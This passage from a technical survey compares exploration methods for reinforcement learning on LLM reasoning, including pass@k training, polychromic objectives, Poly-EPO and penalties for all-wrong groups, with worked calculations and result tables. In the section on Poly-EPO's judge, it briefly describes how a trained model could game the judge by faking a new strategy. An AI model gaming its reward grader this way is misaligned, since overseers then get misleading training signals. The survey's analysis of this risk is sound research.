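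The method then keeps an explorer's solution only if its final answer is correct, it finishes within a token limit and it contains no repetition loops. Of the solutions that pass, it keeps the shortest for each problem, up to 500 in total. The second model, called the student, learns to imitate these solutions and then trains with DAPO on correctness alone. Several explorers can run in parallel. The student can also become the starting point for another round, with λ falling from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

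Every method in the comparison had 300 reinforcement learning updates, except one baseline that had four times as many. Each update used 4 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. Exploration-Distillation used 200 of its updates to train explorers and 100 to train the student. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
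|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times the updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with a direct bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

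The gains are consistent and largest in pass@64. Both filtering and the student's own reinforcement learning seem necessary. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.8 percent with both, 49.8 percent without either one, and 50.1 percent with plain DAPO. The choice of novelty measure mattered less. After one round, the average over the five benchmarks was 48.1 percent with the bonus based on Σ and 47.4 percent with the nearest-neighbor bonus.

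It is less clear how much of the gain comes from exploration. Compared with DAPO, the method adds both a novelty bonus and a stage of imitating short, correct solutions, and the budget of 300 updates doesn't include the imitation. Training an explorer with λ = 0 would separate their effects. With three explorers and four rounds, each explorer makes only 16 or 17 updates per round, which leaves little time to discover new methods.

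Strengthening the bonus also stopped helping the student. When λ rose from 0.5 to 2, the explorer's average number of different final answers per AIME problem rose from 12.6 to 23.6, while the student's fell from 9.9 to 7.9. Each problem has only one correct answer, so the explorer's extra answers were all wrong, even though only correct solutions earned the bonus.

### When no rollout is correct

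The explorer learns nothing from a problem when all its rollouts are wrong, because each rollout gets a novelty bonus of zero and DAPO's dynamic sampling discards the group anyway. The method can help with such a problem only indirectly, by teaching the student more varied approaches on problems the explorer can solve. The higher pass@64 suggests that some of this carries over to problems the base model failed in 64 attempts. But 64 failures don't rule out a success rate of a few percent, so the base model may have been able to solve many of these problems with more attempts.

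The ungated bonuses change the model in different directions. With IMAGINE, if GRPO's advantages are all zero, every wrong rollout has a weight between 0 and 0.5, and the update favors the least familiar ones.

*CDE* adds the surprise bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every rollout is wrong, the bonus therefore determines the whole update, and capping the bonus doesn't limit its effect. If seven wrong rollouts have a surprise of 0.11 and the eighth, also wrong, has 0.22, the eighth gets the same advantage as a lone correct rollout would.

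Disagreement among value heads should fade on an unsolved problem. Every head is trained only on rewards of −1 for that problem, so they all learn to predict failure. The advantage also approaches zero as the predictions become accurate, and the cap shrinks with it.

When every sampled solution is wrong, UpSkill's bonus favors the one most recognizable as the requested strategy. Its theory also offers little when correct solutions are rare, because it assumes that the five strategies together reproduce the base model's behavior. If the base model succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, the strategies' success rates must average 0.1 percent. One attempt with each strategy then has at most a 0.5 percent chance of producing a correct solution, compared with 0.499 percent for five ordinary samples.

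All these methods compute the bonus from the model's probabilities or the texts it has already produced, without using the correct solution. A promising new idea therefore gets the same bonus as equally unfamiliar nonsense. A bonus gated on correctness avoids rewarding nonsense, but it gives no signal when no sampled solution is correct.

Gao and colleagues tested a bonus for wrong rollouts on a model that almost never succeeds. On the puzzles with three or four numbers, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved about 3 of 1,024 test problems (0.3 percent) after ordinary GRPO and about 11 (1.1 percent) with IMAGINE. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 45 percent with GRPO, gained more than 5 percentage points from the same bonus.

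## Objectives that score a set of rollouts: pass@k and polychromic training

The bonuses described so far give each rollout its own score for novelty. A set objective scores several rollouts together, so each rollout's credit depends on the others in its set. Pass@k training treats a set as a success if any rollout in it is correct. Polychromic training multiplies the set's average reward by a measure of its variety. Both tolerate failed attempts better than ordinary training does, but they still need at least one correct rollout among those sampled.

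### Credit for one success in n tries

A set of n independent rollouts for one problem can be scored 1 if at least one rollout is correct and 0 otherwise. The average score is pass@n, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a single rollout is correct. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) define a rollout's credit as the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all sets.

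A set that contains a correct rollout always scores 1, so the credit for a correct rollout is

1 − [1 − (1 − p)^n] = (1 − p)^n

A set that contains a wrong rollout scores 1 only if one of the other n − 1 is correct, so the credit for a wrong rollout is

[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)] − [1 − (1 − p)^n] = (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(n−1)

This equals −p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is never positive. Pass@n training therefore never encourages a failed attempt, however unusual it is.

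The gap between the two credits is (1 − p)^(n−1). Ordinary training follows the gradient of p if it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Since this objective counts n rollouts, its gradient is n(1 − p)^(n−1) times the gradient of p. The table gives the values for sets of 8.

| Success probability p | Credit if correct | Credit if wrong | Weight compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
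| 0.01 | +0.92 | −0.009 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | +0.43 | −0.048 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | +0.10 | −0.033 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.004 | −0.004 | 0.06 |

The objective gives more weight to problems with p below about 0.26 and less to easier ones. When p is 0, a correct rollout would receive the full credit of 1, but the model never samples one, so every rollout receives 0.

The gradient is also weak when p is very small. The gradient of p is p times the average gradient of the correct rollouts, so it shrinks with p, and the extra weight can't exceed the set size n. With sets of 8, the gradient for a problem with p = 0.0001 is less than a tenth of what a problem with p = 0.01 gets under ordinary training.

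### Estimating the gradient from one group

Sampling many separate sets for each problem would take a lot of compute, so practical methods form sets from the rollouts of a single group. A group of 8 rollouts contains 70 sets of 4. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* compares three ways to form these sets. The first splits the group into non-overlapping sets, the second draws random overlapping sets, and the third uses an exact formula that covers every set. Random overlapping sets worked better than non-overlapping ones with the same number of rollouts, and the formula made training more stable.

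When a group is split into separate sets, a wrong rollout receives positive credit if it shares a set with a correct one. To check whether this credit explained the gains, the researchers ran ordinary training but gave 10, 30 or 50 percent of wrong rollouts a reward of 1. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, and the declines grew with the percentage.

As in GRPO, the formula divides by a standard deviation, in this case of the set scores. For a group of 8 rollouts and sets of 4, it gives the following advantages.

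| Correct rollouts out of 8 | GRPO (correct / wrong) | Pass@4 training (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 |

When six rollouts are correct, only two are wrong, so every set of 4 contains a success and nothing is left to improve. With 32 rollouts and sets of 4, the total size of the advantages is largest when 25 percent of the rollouts are correct, compared with 50 percent for GRPO.

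In every row with a signal, the ratio of the two advantages is the same for both methods, because each method gives all correct rollouts one value and all wrong rollouts another, and the values add up to zero across the group. On a single problem, pass@k training therefore updates the model in the same direction as GRPO and changes only the size of the update. It doesn't reward a varied group more than a repetitive one with the same number of successes. Any variety it preserves must come from smaller updates on problems that the model already solves fairly often.

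In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) developed an estimator that works for any k up to the group size. An earlier estimator by Tang and colleagues required the set to be the whole group. The newer one also accepts graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests a program passes. A set's score is then its best reward, and the objective is called max@k. A rollout's credit is the amount by which it raises the best reward of its sets. When rewards are 0 or 1, a correct rollout gets credit only for sets in which it is the sole success, and a wrong rollout gets none. For example, a group of 8 has 70 possible sets of 4. A lone success is in 35 of them, so its credit is 35/70, or 0.5. If there are two successes, each is the sole success in 20 sets, so each gets 20/70, or about 0.29.

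These credits are never negative, so their average is above zero whenever the group contains any credit at all. As Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out, the gradient is still correct on average, but it is noisier than it needs to be. Their remedy, MaxPO, amounts to

advantage = average best reward of sets with the rollout − average best reward of sets without it

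In a group of 8 with one success, this gives the correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1/7, so the group's advantages sum to zero. Within any group, the exact formula above gives advantages proportional to the ones computed this way.

Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with sets of 2 rollouts and estimated gradient noise from the optimizer's running averages. By the end of training, the estimate was 77.4 percent lower than with Walder and Karkhanis's method. Average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks was higher by 2.4 percent for this model and by 5.2 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive when k was very small.

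### Gains at large k and losses at k = 1

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B with groups of 16 on mathematics, code and the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the model must infer a rule from examples of colored grids. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 on held-out problems, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training objective | MATH | HumanEval (code) | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
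| Pass@1 | 22.2 / 42.6 | 37.7 / 61.0 | 2.0 / 8.2 |
| Pass@4 | 21.3 / 47.1 | 36.5 / 69.5 | 22.0 / 38.2 |
| Pass@8 | 20.7 / 48.4 | 35.8 / 71.9 | 26.7 / 44.5 |
| Pass@1 with an entropy bonus | 20.9 / 44.0 | 35.9 / 65.3 | 4.0 / 8.9 |

On mathematics and code, pass@8 training raised pass@16 by 6 to 11 percentage points and lowered pass@1 by about 2. On the ARC puzzles, it greatly improved both. During training, the model solved 84 percent of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 12 percent under ordinary training.

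The ARC result is the strongest evidence that pass@k training can help with problems that initially look unsolvable. The extra weight can't have directly produced the first success on any puzzle, since it applies only after a success appears in the group. It probably helped the model learn more from rare successes on some puzzles, which raised its chances on others. Qu and colleagues tried the same estimator on hard mathematics problems, hoping to keep easier problems from crowding them out.

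This kind of transfer can also do harm. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes when an update that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. This can happen if the heavily weighted problems interfere with the rest. Suppose an update raises p from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard problem and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.45 on an easier one. Average pass@1 falls by 2 percentage points, but average pass@8 rises by about 3.4 points because the model still solves the easier problem within eight tries more than 99 percent of the time.

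One way to avoid the trade-off is to change k during training. Walder and Karkhanis used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 after that. At every k above 1, the resulting model had a higher pass@k than a model trained the ordinary way, with no loss in pass@1.

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar effect on the Enigmata puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Pass@1 was 12.9 percent after ordinary training, 17.9 percent after pass@k training, and 30.8 percent after pass@k training followed by ordinary training. Much of the last increase came from cryptography puzzles, where accuracy rose from 14.0 to 96.9 percent. The two-stage method helped most where ordinary training had stalled. With the 32-billion-parameter model, ordinary training alone already solved 95.8 percent of the cryptography puzzles, and the two-stage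 method raised overall pass@1 only from 45.2 to 46.8 percent.

### Scoring a set for both success and variety

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an objective that does distinguish a varied set from a repetitive one. They define set reinforcement learning as maximizing the average value of a score

f(rollout 1, rollout 2, …, rollout n)

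where no fixed score for individual rollouts could replace f. The average reward of a set doesn't qualify, for example, because maximizing it is the same as ordinary training.

All rollouts in a set receive the same advantage, which is the set's score minus the average score of sets from the same starting point. The update doesn't separate each rollout's contribution to the score. A failed rollout in a high-scoring set therefore becomes more likely along with the successful ones, although it may also appear in low-scoring sets, which make it less likely.

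The polychromic score is

f = average reward of the set × diversity of the set

with both factors between 0 and 1. Diversity is the fraction of rollouts that differ in kind, or 0 if all of them are alike. If two of four rollouts succeed with a reward of 1 and the four show three kinds of behavior, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Four identical successes score 0, and so do four completely different failures.

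Hamid and colleagues prove that, in a simplified one-step problem, this objective stops concentrating probability on a successful action once that action becomes likely enough. Unlike an additive bonus, the polychromic score has no coefficient to set, but the set size and diversity measure still affect the balance between variety and success.

### Polychromic PPO

The first algorithm for this objective, polychromic PPO, compares sets of rollouts that start from the same state. It collects them by vine sampling, which means returning to intermediate states and running new rollouts from there. The agent first completes 8 rollouts. The trainer then picks two evenly spaced states along each one and runs 8 new rollouts from each state, for a total of 8 + 8 × 2 × 8 = 136 rollouts. All the methods in the comparison had this budget.

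At each chosen state, the trainer forms four sets of four rollouts from the eight new ones and scores each set. Actions taken from that state receive the advantage of their set, while other actions keep the usual PPO advantage. In the grid worlds described below, the set's advantage also applies to the next five steps, because the ordinary updates could otherwise undo the exploration immediately afterward. Hamid and colleagues also needed a KL penalty, because performance collapsed without it on some tasks.

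The experiments used BabyAI and Minigrid, in which a small neural network moves an agent through rooms with locked doors, keys and balls. BabyAI tasks come with written instructions. The network first learned from expert demonstrations and then trained on 50 fixed combinations of layout and mission per task. Two rollouts counted as different if they visited different sets of rooms. The table gives success rates in percent. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and UCB is the 1/√N count bonus.

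| Task | Before training | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with UCB | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 45.4 | 47.8 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

Polychromic PPO had the highest success rate on three tasks and nearly matched REINFORCE with UCB on the other two. The share of BabyAI layouts it solved at least once kept rising until about 80 attempts, whereas the other methods leveled off near 20 attempts and ended up below the original network. It also kept its advantage when the agent started in an unfamiliar room, succeeding 60.6 percent of the time on Goto, compared with 41.3 percent for REINFORCE and 21.1 percent for PPO.

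In the third test, Algorithmic Creativity, a small language model had to name triangles in a graph it knew only from training. After ordinary PPO, the model produced more valid triangles than before, but fewer distinct ones. With polychromic PPO, it produced slightly fewer valid triangles than with ordinary PPO but more distinct ones, including more that were absent from the pretraining data. The task suits the polychromic objective well because, unlike most mathematics problems, it has many correct answers and an obvious way to tell them apart.

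Vine sampling also requires an environment that the trainer can reset to an earlier state. Resetting is easy with text because the trainer can reuse the first part of a solution, but generating many long continuations from each point takes a lot of compute.

### Poly-EPO

Orney and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in Poly-EPO, published in April 2026. It avoids vine sampling by building all its sets from one ordinary group. The model writes 8 solutions to a problem, and a second language model, the judge, sorts them into clusters by strategy. The trainer then forms all 70 sets of 4 and scores each one as

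f = average reward × (number of different clusters in the set / 4)

Once the judge has labeled the 8 solutions, scoring the 70 sets takes only counting. Each set's advantage is its score minus the average over all 70. A solution's marginal advantage, which replaces the usual GRPO advantage, is the average advantage of the 35 sets that contain the solution. Orney and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is correct on average, up to a constant factor.

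As a smaller example, suppose four rollouts have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first three use strategy A and the fourth uses strategy B. With sets of three, the scores are as follows.

| Rollouts in the set | Average reward | Diversity | Score | Set advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/36 | −1/36 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 8/36 | +3/36 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 8/36 | +3/36 |
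| 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | −5/36 |

The average score is 5/36. Each rollout belongs to three sets, and averaging their advantages gives

- rollout 1 (correct, A): (−1 + 3 + 3)/108 = +5/108
- rollout 2 (wrong, A): (−1 + 3 − 5)/108 = −3/108
- rollout 3 (wrong, A): (−1 + 3 − 5)/108 = −3/108
- rollout 4 (wrong, B): (3 + 3 − 5)/108 = +1/108

The update makes the failed attempt that used a different strategy more likely and the two failed repeats less likely. Pass@3 training on the same group would give the correct rollout +1/4 and each of the three wrong ones −1/12, regardless of strategy.

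If rollout 1 is also wrong, every set has an average reward of 0, so every score and every advantage is 0, even though the fourth rollout still uses a different strategy.

### How the signal changes with more successes

The fourth rollout, which tries a different strategy, gets more encouragement as more of the other rollouts succeed. In this table, the first three rollouts always use strategy A, and the fourth always uses strategy B and is wrong. Only the number of correct rollouts among the first three changes.

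| Correct rollouts | Correct, strategy A | Wrong, strategy A | Wrong, strategy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +5/108 | −3/108 | +1/108 |
| 2 | +2/108 | −6/108 | +2/108 |
| 3 | −1/108 | none | +3/108 |

In the last row, the update makes the three correct solutions slightly less likely and the wrong one more likely. Orney and colleagues designed the method this way so that the incentive to explore would remain as accuracy improves. However, this means the method gives no incentive to explore when the model has no working strategy, and the strongest incentive when it least needs a new one.

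It could also hold down pass@1. Consider an extreme case in which the model has one correct strategy and every wrong solution uses a strategy of its own. For sets of 4, the average score works out to

p − (3/4)p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, so the objective would score a model that fails a third of the time higher than one that always succeeds. The actual effect should be weaker, because real failures often repeat the same method with an arithmetic error and so add less to the set's score.

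### The covariance term

Orney and colleagues describe the objective as creating a synergy between exploration and reward. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so for the sets that contain a given rollout

average score = average reward × average diversity + covariance of reward and diversity

The covariance is positive when more successful sets also tend to be more varied. Subtracting the average score of all sets gives the marginal advantage.

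In the example with one success, the three sets that contain rollout 4 have an average reward of 2/9, and each has a diversity of 2/3. Because their diversity doesn't vary, the covariance between reward and diversity is 0, and their average score is 4/27, just above the overall average of 5/36. The sets that contain rollout 2 have the same average reward but an average diversity of only 5/9. Their covariance is −1/81, because one of the two more diverse sets is the one without a success. Rollout 2 therefore has a lower average score than rollout 4, mostly because of the lower diversity and partly because of the negative covariance.

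Poly-EPO gates its bonus on the whole group of rollouts, so one correct rollout makes it possible to reward variety among the incorrect ones. A bonus gated on each rollout separately would have no term for that variety.

### Tests on mathematics problems

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, using groups of 8 and solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that adds a diversity bonus to each rollout's reward. The bonus uses the same judge and clusters as Poly-EPO and is larger for rollouts in smaller clusters. Comparing Poly-EPO with this version helps separate the effect of the set objective from the effect of clustering by strategy.

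On six test sets, including recent AIME and HMMT competitions, Poly-EPO raised pass@k by up to 20 percent, and the gains grew with k. Both GRPO versions fell below the untrained base model at large k, in some tests from k = 32 onward. When the researchers chose the final answer by a vote among the solutions, Poly-EPO was at least as accurate as the other methods, even though its votes were more divided. Its solutions to the same problem also diverged earlier in the text, which is more consistent with different approaches than with late changes of wording.

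During training, the number of different strategies among correct solutions fell under GRPO after about 200 steps, stayed roughly level with the additive bonus, and rose steadily under Poly-EPO. This evidence is weaker than the pass@k results because the judge that counted the strategies also supplied the training signal. For much of the run, both exploration methods produced at least one correct rollout on a larger share of training problems than GRPO did. So the additive bonus helped the model find correct solutions during training, even though it didn't preserve pass@k on new problems.

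Poly-EPO and the GRPO baseline differ in more than their objectives. The baseline averages the loss over the length of each solution, while Poly-EPO divides by a fixed maximum length. This affects how strongly training reinforces long solutions, so it may account for some of the difference in results. The experiment also had no pass@k training baseline, so we can't tell how much of the gain requires a judge and how much would come from giving less weight to problems the model already solves.

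Orney and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on two tasks with unlimited valid solutions: multiplying by splitting up the numbers, and finding a point that satisfies a polynomial equation. GRPO soon settled on a single successful strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. On the polynomial task, though, any new value of x counted as a new strategy, so (1, 11) and (2, 17) would be two strategies for y = x² + 3x + 7 even if the model found both by substituting a number for x.

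### Optimism that depends on one success

Orney and colleagues call their method optimistic because it can reinforce a new strategy before that strategy has produced a reward. They give the example of an agent that should keep refining a promising but failing program instead of immediately returning to an exhaustive search that works. Poly-EPO can reinforce the failed attempt in this case because the exhaustive search provides the success that makes the attempt valuable.

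The classic form of optimism asks for less. UCB1 favors a barely tried option even if no option has paid anything yet, and an additive diversity bonus behaves similarly. With reward r + λ × diversity, a wrong rollout has a positive advantage if

its diversity > average diversity + p/λ

Orney and colleagues criticize this rule because the threshold rises with accuracy. With λ = 0.5 and p above 0.5, no wrong rollout can reach the threshold, since diversity can't exceed 1. But at p = 0 the last term disappears, and any wrong rollout with above-average diversity gains probability. In an all-wrong group with strategies A, A, A and B, the added bonus in their GRPO baseline would be 1 for B and 1/9 for each A. Training with that baseline would therefore favor B, while Poly-EPO would do nothing.

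The additive bonus therefore has its strongest effect on unsolved problems and little effect on problems the model already solves, where Poly-EPO encourages the most exploration. Poly-EPO can help with an unsolved problem only through what the model learns on other problems.

Even when one rollout succeeds, its success doesn't show that the different attempt was a good idea. In the worked example, strategy B gains because it differs from A, and the correct rollout's reward contains no information about whether B could work.

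### The cost and reliability of the judge

The judge has to read all 8 solutions to a problem at once. The main experiment used 128 problems per step for 850 steps, so it required about 109,000 judgments, each covering up to roughly 33,000 tokens of solutions. The judge was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is about the same size as the model being trained. If each solution could run to 32,000 tokens, as in the tests that Qu and colleagues used to select hard problems, the judge might have to read 256,000 tokens at once. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that comparing solutions over such long texts remains difficult for many judges.

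The judge's instructions are to group solutions by their overall method and the techniques they use at key steps, and to ignore wording, tone and the final answer. An arithmetic slip doesn't count as a new strategy. During training, the models sometimes wrote gibberish or jumped straight to a guess. The judge puts such outputs in a separate cluster that adds nothing to diversity, because they could otherwise be counted as new strategies. If rollout 4 in the example were gibberish, it would get −1/108, the same as the two other failures.

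This rule catches only failures that the judge recognizes. Two solutions share a cluster only if they use the same technique at every key step, so a model might get credit for a new strategy by changing one step that doesn't affect whether the solution works. It might also describe an unusual method and then solve the problem in the usual way. Orney and colleagues warn that their method may be exploitable in this way. A more capable judge would be harder to exploit, but it would also use more compute on every group, including groups with no correct solution, where its clusters don't affect the update.

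## Drawing a training signal from wrong answers alone

Poly-EPO can reward variety among wrong rollouts only if the group also contains a correct one. Several other methods give wrong rollouts a nonzero advantage even when every rollout in the group is wrong. Most penalize the wrong rollouts in the hope that the lost probability will go to a correct solution. These methods use only the verifier's zeros and the model's own probabilities.

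### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a problem has four possible answers, and the model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3, C with 0.0999 and D with 0.0001. Only D is correct. If training could delete A and rescale the rest to sum to 1, D would rise to 0.0001/0.4, or 0.00025. Deleting B as well would raise D to 0.001. Even then, a group of 8 samples would contain a correct answer less than 1 percent of the time.

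A gradient step is less effective than deletion. The softmax function turns the model's scores, or logits, into probabilities. Penalizing a sampled A lowers A's logit in proportion to one minus its probability (1 − 0.6 = 0.4) and raises every other logit in proportion to that option's current probability. A step size of 1 gives the following result.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
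|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.438 |
| B (wrong) | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.441 |
| C (wrong) | 0.0999 | +0.0999 | 0.120 |
| D (correct) | 0.0001 | +0.0001 | 0.000109 |

B receives 87 percent of the probability that A loses, and D receives about 0.006 percent.

Penalizing B then pushes A back up. If a group of 8 contains five As, two Bs and one C, and every rollout gets the same penalty of 1, the logits of A, B, C and D change on average by −0.025, +0.05, −0.025 and +0.0001. An answer's logit falls only if the answer came up more often than its probability predicts. Over many groups, the changes to the wrong answers' logits nearly cancel, and D's logit rises by about 0.0001 per step. This calculation gives each answer its own logit, whereas a real model's penalties fall on tokens that many solutions share.

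### Training only on wrong rollouts

Penalizing wrong answers can still improve a model considerably. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, sampling 8 rollouts per problem and updating only on the wrong ones. Pass@1 was close to that of PPO and GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 matched or exceeded its base model's and was generally higher than that of models trained with other methods. Training only on correct rollouts also raised pass@1, but pass@k fell below the base model's for k above 8.

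Entropy on test problems stayed near the base model's level when training used only wrong rollouts, and fell quickly when it used only correct ones. The softmax example suggests why. Reinforcing one correct solution takes probability from all the others, including other correct ones. Penalizing a wrong solution shifts probability to the alternatives the model already favors, which works well if the most likely of them is correct.

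Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines what a model already knows, and their experiment with Qwen3-4B fits this conclusion. They trained and tested the model with its "thinking" mode switched off. Training on wrong rollouts brought it to 94.0 percent pass@1 and 98.0 percent pass@64 on MATH, close to the 94.5 and 97.8 percent that the thinking mode scored without further training.

The wrong rollouts in these runs came from both all-wrong groups and problems the model often solved, so the results don't isolate the effect of all-wrong groups. A variant in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) keeps only rollouts with a negative GRPO advantage. No rollout in an all-wrong group has a negative advantage, so this variant gets no training signal from such groups.

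### Rules for an all-wrong group

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an imagined correct rollout when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. With eight real rewards of 0 and one imagined reward of 1, the mean is 1/9 and the standard deviation is 0.314, so each real rollout gets an advantage of −0.35. In a group of G real rollouts that all fail, each gets −1/√G. Because every failure gets the same penalty, the cancellation described above applies. NGRPO also lowers advantages in mixed groups. In a group of 8 with one success, the correct rollout's advantage drops from +2.65 to +1.87, and each wrong one's drops from −0.38 to −0.53.

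LENS, from Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, penalizes confident mistakes more. They treat the model's probability for a solution as a prediction that the solution is correct, and fit those predictions to the verifier's verdicts by maximum likelihood. In an all-wrong group this leads to

reward = −(1/G) × c / (2 × highest c in the group − c)

where c is the geometric mean of the rollout's token probabilities. The trainer then subtracts the group mean and multiplies by 0.25. Suppose seven of eight wrong rollouts have c = 0.9 and the eighth has c = 0.8. Their rewards are −0.125 and −0.1, and their final advantages are about −0.0008 and +0.0055. So LENS, like the surprise bonus in *CDE*, makes the least confident failure more likely, though with a far smaller weight. The advantages sum to zero, which means that in the four-answer example D's logit wouldn't move at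 all.

RL-ZVP, from Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, sets a separate penalty for each token:

advantage = −0.1 × (highest entropy in the rollout − entropy at this token)

If the highest entropy is 2, a token with an entropy of 0.01 gets −0.199 and one with an entropy of 1.5 gets −0.05. Le and colleagues penalize uncertain tokens less because the reasoning can branch there, and they want the model to be able to return to those branches later. Routine tokens get the largest penalties, but the softmax offsets much of this difference. A penalty changes a sampled token's logit in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability, so the logit of a token with probability 0.999 barely changes. RL-ZVP also uses all-correct groups, where each token gets +0.1 times its entropy.

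ExTra gives its novelty bonus only to correct rollouts, so when none is correct, Hu and colleagues reuse part of a failed one. They cut the failed rollouts into partial solutions and pick the one with the lowest average token entropy, after smoothing the values across similar texts. This partial solution goes back in the queue as the start of a later prompt, and only the newly written tokens enter the update.

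Restarting from a partial solution can help because the success probability p is an average over all the ways a solution might begin, so at least one beginning must have a success probability of p or higher. If one beginning in ten leads to success 1 percent of the time and the others never do, p is 0.1 percent, and restarting from the good one raises the chance tenfold. But good beginnings are hard to identify. Across 600 partial solutions to hard problems, low entropy was the best of 21 indicators of later success, yet the correlation between entropy and success was only −0.23. If all the continuations fail as well, the group still has no gradient.

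### How much the all-wrong groups contribute

All four papers report tests of their methods without the part that handles all-wrong groups. The figures are percentages, except NGRPO's, which is a single score for the whole pass@k curve up to k = 256.

| Method and measure | GRPO | Method without its all-wrong part | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ZVP, accuracy on three benchmarks | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.9 |
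| NGRPO, pass@k score on the 2025 AIME | 28.3 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| LENS, pass@1 on MATH | 56.9 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| ExTra, pass@1 on six benchmarks | 47.1 | 51.1 | 52.0 |

The all-wrong groups thus added between 0.7 and about 2 points. These gains are averages over benchmarks, and none shows that a model solved a training problem it had never solved before. Feng and colleagues come closest to showing this, with larger gains on the two hardest levels of MATH, but the model may already have been able to solve some problems at those levels.

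Some of these differences could be noise. The LENS comparison used one training run per version. For RL-ZVP, Le and colleagues reported the best checkpoint on each of the three benchmarks, and most of the 2-point difference comes from AMC23. Average accuracy also depended heavily on the coefficient. It was 49.9 percent with 0.1, but 46.8 percent with 0.05 and 45.8 percent with 0.3, no better than GRPO. In ExTra, restarting without the novelty bonus raised pass@1 by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.2.

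RL-ZVP got its best result with Qwen3-8B-Base, which initially solved fewer than 5 percent of the DAPO problems in each batch. The model's final average over six benchmarks was 55.1 percent with RL-ZVP and 49.9 percent with GRPO. RL-ZVP also avoided a sharp early drop in accuracy that occurred with GRPO. But the model recovered under GRPO and learned a good deal from the same data, so many of the problems it failed early on can't have been far beyond its ability.

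*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) used RL-ZVP in training a model at the hundred-billion-parameter scale. It first reduced the number of groups with equal rewards by other means, then applied RL-ZVP to the roughly 5 percent that remained. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), RL-ZVP slightly outscored ReLIFT, which trains on a stronger model's solutions, on text tasks with two small Qwen3.5 models (29.0 against 28.1 percent, and 47.5 against 47.1 percent), but ReLIFT did better on tasks with images.

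### When elimination can reach the correct answer

Elimination works if there are few plausible answers and the correct one already has an appreciable probability. If C and D in the example each had a probability of 0.05, deleting A and B would raise D to 0.5. But about a third of groups of 8 samples would already contain a success, so ordinary GRPO would also learn the correct answer. When D starts at 0.0001, penalties have to suppress nearly everything else the model might write before D appears.

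A small set of possible answers helps more. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted the MATH training problems by the form of their answers and found that 56 percent have answers from a limited set. In 24 percent of the problems, the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, so a random guess in that range would be correct 4.8 percent of the time. A group of 8 such guesses would include a correct one about a third of the time. For the 21 percent whose answer is an algebraic expression, a random guess has almost no chance of being correct.

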